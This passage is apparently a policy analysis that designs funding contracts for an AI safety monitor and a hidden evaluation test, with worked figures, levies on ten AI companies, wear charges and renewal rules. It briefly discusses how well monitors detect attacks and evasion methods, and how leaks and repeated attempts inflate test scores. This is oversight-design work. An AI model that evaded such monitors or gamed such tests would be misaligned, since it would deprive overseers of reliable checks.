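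Regular tenders invite competition, but the funder mostly compares promises, and the existing developer knows far more than anyone else about what the job costs. That developer also has little reason to invest in the last year of a contract it may lose. The funder can get better evidence by reserving part of the budget for a second developer, whose monitor runs on a sample of the same traffic without blocking anything. The funder can then compare the two monitors on identical requests. This arrangement costs extra, and it measures detection better than it measures customer support, because the second developer has few customers to help. It also gives the funder a working replacement if the main developer fails or has to be dismissed.

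## Two example contracts, with numbers

A funder could combine these terms into one contract for a monitor and another for a hidden-test service. In both examples, ten AI companies must pay into a pooled fund, which pays the developer. The sums, percentages and deadlines are illustrative unless credited to a named source.

### The monitor's fee

The imaginary monitor has the same costs as before: £6m a year, plus £0.10 per 1,000 checks. The fund pays a fixed fee of £8m a year, but withholds £1.2m (15 per cent) until it has test results. A developer that earned none of the withheld money would still receive £6.8m, enough to cover its fixed costs, but its profit would fall from £2m to £0.8m.

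The fund also repays the developer's computing costs, so neither the developer nor the AI companies have much reason to limit checks. With no charge per check, the demand curve used earlier gives 40m units a year. Computing then costs £4m, and the fund has to raise £12m in total.

| | Use halves (20m units) | Expected use (40m units) | Use doubles (80m units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing costs repaid | £2m | £4m | £8m |
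| Developer's income | £10m | £12m | £16m |
| Profit with all the withheld money | £2m | £2m | £2m |
| Profit with none of it | £0.8m | £0.8m | £0.8m |
| Profit if paid £0.30 per unit instead | −£2m | £2m | £10m |
| Profit if paid a flat £12m instead | £4m | £2m | −£2m |

The developer's income rises with use, but only by as much as its costs do, as long as the repayment matches the real cost of computing. If that cost fell to 5p a unit and the fund kept paying 10p, the developer would make an extra £2m a year at 40m units. The fund should therefore reset the rate every quarter using the developer's audited bills.

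### Splitting the cost among ten companies

Suppose the ten companies earn £100bn a year from AI between them. To raise £12m, the fund needs 0.012 per cent of that, or £120 for every £1m of revenue.

| Company | AI revenue | Yearly levy |
|---|---|---|
| A | £40bn | £4.8m |
| B | £25bn | £3.0m |
| C | £15bn | £1.8m |
| D | £8bn | £960,000 |
| E | £4bn | £480,000 |
| F | £3bn | £360,000 |
| G | £2bn | £240,000 |
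| H | £1.5bn | £180,000 |
| I | £1bn | £120,000 |
| J | £0.5bn | £60,000 |

The fund collects the £8m in advance and collects the computing costs each quarter. Every bill rises by a third if use doubles and falls by a sixth if it halves.

Under a levy on revenue, an extra check still costs the company that runs it a little. Company A pays 40 per cent of all computing costs, so each extra unit it uses adds 4p to its own bill, while company J pays only 0.05p. If each company's use is proportional to its revenue and responds to price as in the earlier example, these charges reduce total use by about 1m units, or 2.5 per cent. A government or donor could remove the effect by paying the £4m itself, but that is a lot of money for such a small gain in use.

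Revenue is also only a rough guide to risk. Company J might have the most dangerous model but the fewest customers, in which case it would pay only a small levy. That is acceptable as long as the contract gives it the same monitoring as every other company.

### What the developer must do to earn the withheld £1.2m

Half of the money depends on detection. An outside tester runs 500 new attacks each quarter, with the monitor set to flag 0.1 per cent of harmless requests. The developer receives £30,000 for each percentage point of attacks caught above 70 per cent, up to £600,000 at 90 per cent. A monitor that catches 80 per cent in the long run should earn £300,000, but on a single test of 500 attacks, luck could easily put the payment anywhere between £195,000 and £405,000. Averaging four quarterly tests halves that range.

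Another £300,000 depends on repairs. The developer loses £25,000 for each dangerous attack that still gets through seven days after someone reports it. The last £300,000 depends on availability, and the developer loses £30,000 for each day of failure.

The draft contract for the English antibiotic pilot, NHS England's *NHS Terms and Conditions for the Supply of Goods (Contract Version)* (2018), uses a simpler scale, rating each main duty green, amber or red. An amber rating costs the company 0.5 per cent of the annual price and a red one 1 per cent. Two amber periods in a row count as red, so a company cannot be slightly late every month and lose only the smaller amount. If the company fails to send a report, the NHS presumes that everything in it would have been red. The monitor contract includes the same rule, because otherwise a developer with bad figures might do better to withhold them.

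### Clauses for the monitor

| Clause | Terms |
|---|---|
| Permitted use | AI companies may run the monitor on all live traffic, and during training to alert staff. They may not use its verdicts to reward a model or choose training examples. A company that exceeds twice its forecast must explain why, and the fund may charge it 10p a unit for duplicate checks. |
| Updates | The developer updates the monitor at least monthly. If the fund asks for a change, the developer replies within three weeks with a price and a timetable. It may refuse only if the change is unlawful or technically impossible. |
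| Reporting | Within four weeks of the end of each quarter, the developer reports use by company, false alarms, failures and unrepaired weaknesses. It reports any new method of evasion at once. |
| Renewal | The contract lasts three years. The fund may extend it by up to three years at a time, after comparing the monitor with at least one rival on the same traffic. |
| Exit | The fund may leave with six months' notice, or 30 days' notice if detection stays below 60 per cent for two quarters. The developer keeps the monitor running until the end and hands over its records of attacks. |

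Several of these terms are adapted from the antibiotic draft, including the three-week reply and the six months' notice, which was optional in that draft. NHS England also required companies to report any new resistance as soon as they identified it, wherever in the world it appeared. For a monitor, the equivalent of new resistance is an attack that first succeeds against a customer outside the scheme.

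The six months' notice gives the ten companies time to install a replacement and the developer time to find other work for its staff. Thirty days is short for such a change, so the fund should use that right only if a second monitor is ready to take over.

### Charging for wear on a hidden test

The hidden-test service employs 20 people at a total cost of £3m a year. The fund pays it a fixed £3.3m. Each version of the test costs a further £400,000 to write and supports 50 scored attempts, so

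wear charge = £400,000 / 50 = £8,000 per attempt

The user pays this charge into a replacement fund, which can spend it only on new versions, so the developer gains nothing from extra attempts.

British train operators already pay for wear on the track. The charge they pay Network Rail, which owns most of the track, is meant to recover the operating, maintenance and renewal costs that vary with traffic, according to Network Rail's *Conclusions on the allocation of the Variable Usage Charge* (2017). The consultancy CEPA explains that the amount depends on the number, type and weight of an operator's trains. A test could use a similar scale, so that an attempt that returns ten separate verdicts, for example, counts as several attempts.

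The £400,000 is a plausible price for questions written by experts. Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, estimate that the questions in GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional work, cost more than $500,000 to produce. They generated their own questions by machine for under $1,000, but acknowledge that GDPval's are better. If machines learn to write good enough questions, a version costing £1,000 would reduce the charge to £20, leaving little reason to ration attempts. The fund should therefore recalculate the charge for every new version.

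### Thirty attempts and 150

Kalkar and colleagues note that leading AI companies release a new model about every two months. Ten companies would then need 60 release tests a year, and 15 more attempts for retests and other purposes would bring the total to 75. The table compares this with a quiet year and a very busy one.

| | 30 attempts | 75 attempts | 150 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test versions used up | 0.6 | 1.5 | 3 |
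| Paid into the replacement fund | £240,000 | £600,000 | £1.2m |
| Developer's fixed fee | £3.3m | £3.3m | £3.3m |
| Extra staff, repaid at cost | £0 | £0 | £0.5m |
| Developer's profit | £0.3m | £0.3m | £0.3m |
| Profit if paid £44,000 per attempt instead | −£1.7m | £0.3m | £3.1m |

Each attempt takes staff time as well as wearing out the test. If running and reporting one takes 15 working days, 150 attempts take 2,250 days, about half of what 20 people can work in a year. A developer with a fixed fee and no help would be tempted to rush the reports or let a queue build up. For each attempt above 100, the fund therefore pays £10,000 for temporary staff, with no profit margin.

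At 150 attempts, each version lasts only four months. The developer needs a finished spare, or testing will stop whenever a version runs out or leaks. The spare costs the fund another £400,000 at the start. The antibiotic draft similarly required companies to keep at least six months' stock in England.

With only 30 attempts in a year, a version still has attempts left when the contract replaces it, because models improve so quickly that each version is replaced after a year at the latest. The charges raise £240,000, which is £160,000 less than a new version costs, and the levy has to cover the difference. The £8,000 charge also overstates the cost of one more attempt in such a year, because the developer would replace the version at the end of the year anyway. The fund could then afford to pay for more attempts itself.

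The English antibiotic scheme keeps a company's income steady in another way. NHS England's *The Antimicrobial Products Subscription Model* (2023) explains that hospitals pay the company for each pack, and every quarter the NHS pays the difference between a quarter of the annual fee and that quarter's sales. On a £10m fee, a company with £0.5m of sales in a quarter receives a top-up of £2m, and one with £1.5m of sales receives £1m. A higher price per pack moves part of the cost from the NHS's central budget to hospitals but doesn't change the company's total income. An evaluator could collect the wear charge in the same way, but a separate replacement fund is safer because it keeps the money for new items and gives the evaluator no sales to under-report.

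### Whether £8,000 deters necessary tests

A large AI company will hardly notice the charge. According to R&D World, one standard run of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, cost $26,098 in computing. At $1.30 to the pound, the wear charge would add about 40 per cent to that. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the cost of testing frontier models is rising between threefold and eighteenfold a year. If computing costs only tripled over the next year, the charge would then add about 13 per cent.

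The charge could matter more for small developers. *The Price of Progress* (2025) warns that the rising price of testing burdens small academic groups. *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (2026) says that testing on private data can limit how often people test and put open-source developers at a disadvantage.

The levy therefore pays the £8,000 fee for the first test of each new model and for one retest after a failure. The replacement fund still receives its money, and no company can save money by releasing an untested model or leaving a repair unchecked. If 60 of the 75 attempts qualify, this adds £480,000 to the levy, bringing it to £3.78m. Company A would pay about £1.5m of that and company J about £19,000.

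Small developers could also pay half price for further attempts. Ten such attempts would cost the levy only £40,000. There is a precedent in Britain, where the rail regulator, ORR, is phasing in the wear charge for freight and charter trains. The charge will reach full cost in the last year of the 2024–29 funding period.

Routine checks do not need hidden test items. GardenBench tests everyday tasks, costs less than $50 for a complete daily run, and can detect changes a company makes to a model after release. A cheap public test of safeguards could work the same way, with a hidden test run only when the results shift.

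### Clauses for the hidden test

| Clause | Terms |
|---|---|
| Permitted use | Each AI company, including its subsidiaries and contractors, may make ten attempts on a version. It must delete all test data. It receives one of three results: pass, fail or insufficient evidence. |
| Updates | The developer replaces a version after 50 attempts, after 12 months or on evidence of a leak, whichever comes first. It checks the items for faults whenever a much stronger model appears. |
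| Reporting | The developer publishes each result within 30 days of the model's release. It states the versions of the test and the model, how many attempts the company had already made, and which tools the model could use. |
| Renewal | The contract lasts three years, with extensions of up to three. The fund recalculates the wear charge for each new version. |
| Exit | The fund owns the items. A departing developer hands them over, deletes its copies and may not advise AI companies on them until the fund retires the version. |

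Without the limit of ten attempts, one company could use all 50. By the earlier formula, ten pass-or-fail results on 2,000 items keep the error within about 5 points, but 50 results would allow an error of nearly 10 points.

Kalkar and colleagues propose letting evaluators report "insufficient evidence" as a finding. Otherwise, a company that withheld information might pass.

The clause on faults is there because stronger models expose mistakes that nobody had noticed. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recounts that OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-Bench Pro, a programming test, in July 2026 after an audit estimated that about 30 per cent of its tasks were broken. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), which describes a corrected version, reports that studying strong models' failures revealed 39 faulty tasks that an inspection of the test itself had missed. The replacement fund should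 pay to repair faults that the developer reports first, and the developer should pay to repair those that others find. If the developer had to pay for every repair, it would have a reason not to report the faults it found.

The reporting clause calls for details of each run because keeping the test items private prevents only some problems. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) distinguishes five ways that exposure to the test can make a score unreliable, and finds that private items address only one. Another arises during the run, so the developer cannot rule it out when first issuing the test. The paper accepts "unknown" as a valid answer, which is better than a blank that readers may take to mean there was no problem.

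A company that leaks a version should also pay for the attempts it destroys. If the leak comes after ten attempts, 40 remain, so the company should pay 40 × £8,000 = £320,000 into the replacement fund. For a large company, exclusion may be the more serious penalty. ARC Prize can cancel a rule-breaker's results, announce the cancellation and bar the company from future tests. A permanent ban would be a mistake for a compulsory safety test, because it would leave the company's later models unexamined. The fund could instead publish the breach and test the company on fresh items at the company's expense.

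### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Data that would reveal it | Trigger for a review |
|---|---|---|
| Falling detection on fresh cases | Quarterly tests of 500 new attacks, with an old, unchanged version tested alongside | The current monitor's lead over the old version shrinks by 7 points |
| Unused licences | Units checked by each company, compared with its total traffic | A company checks less than half its traffic, or total use falls below 13m units |
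| Rising queues | Days between a request and the start of a test, and models released before their results | A typical wait above ten working days, or any release before a result |
| Scores that outpace independent tests | Scores on the hidden test and on 200 new items written by another team | A gap of more than 6 points |
| No rival bids | Number of qualified bids, and the reasons other developers give for not bidding | Fewer than two bids |

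Each trigger should start an investigation, because most have more than one possible cause. A company may leave a licence unused because the monitor slows its replies, or because it has built a better one. The figure of 13m units comes from the earlier assumption that a unit is worth an average of 50p to users and 20p to outsiders. Below 13m units, the monitor would be worth less than the fund pays for it.

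A queue may mean that the developer has too few staff or that companies are asking for needless reruns. The fund can tell these apart by counting how many waiting requests are for new models.

The 6-point trigger allows for chance, since a score based on 200 items is imprecise. A larger gap could come from a leak, from repeated attempts, or from new items that are harder than the old ones. Testing a model released before the hidden test existed would help, because that model cannot have learned the items. If it shows the same gap, the new items are probably just harder. Some competitions avoid using reused items for important decisions. One bases its prizes entirely on a rerun with newly generated test cases, according to an organiser's reply on the AIcrowd forum, *Phase 1 final evaluation question*.

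A test can also stop being useful without leaking. The strongest systems now fail fewer than 1 per cent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro V2, so small differences between their scores mean little. The fund could publish a hidden test once it reaches this point, and companies could use it to check that an update has not broken something that used to work.

A lack of bids may mean that the tender requires experience only the current developer has, or allows too little time. Before concluding that no rival exists, the fund should ask other developers why they didn't bid.

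### When to renew, reprice or end a contract

Six months before a contract expires, the fund compares the current developer with the best rival:

highest price worth paying = rival's price + (switching cost / years in the new contract) − yearly value of the rival's better performance

Suppose a rival offers to run the monitor for £11.5m a year, including computing. With a standard connection, switching costs the ten companies £0.3m in total, or £0.1m a year over three years. If both monitors work equally well, the fund should pay the current developer no more than £11.6m a year. If the rival's monitor catches two percentage points more of the attacks, and each point is worth £0.2m a year, the limit falls to £11.2m. With no rival, the fund has to set the price from the developer's audited costs plus a fixed profit margin.

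For the hidden test, the fund also updates the wear charge. If the latest version cost £500,000 and leaked after 40 attempts, the next charge is £12,500 unless the fund has recovered money from whoever leaked it.

The fund then applies this rule in order:

1. End the contract if the tool has missed its minimum standard for two quarters and the developer's plan to correct it has failed, or if the tool is worth less than it costs at any price the developer will accept.
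2. Reprice if the current price is above the limit in the formula, or if audited costs have changed by more than 10 per cent. If the developer refuses a price within the limit, give the contract to the rival.
3. Otherwise, renew on the same terms for up to three years. If a warning sign is still unexplained, renew for one year only.
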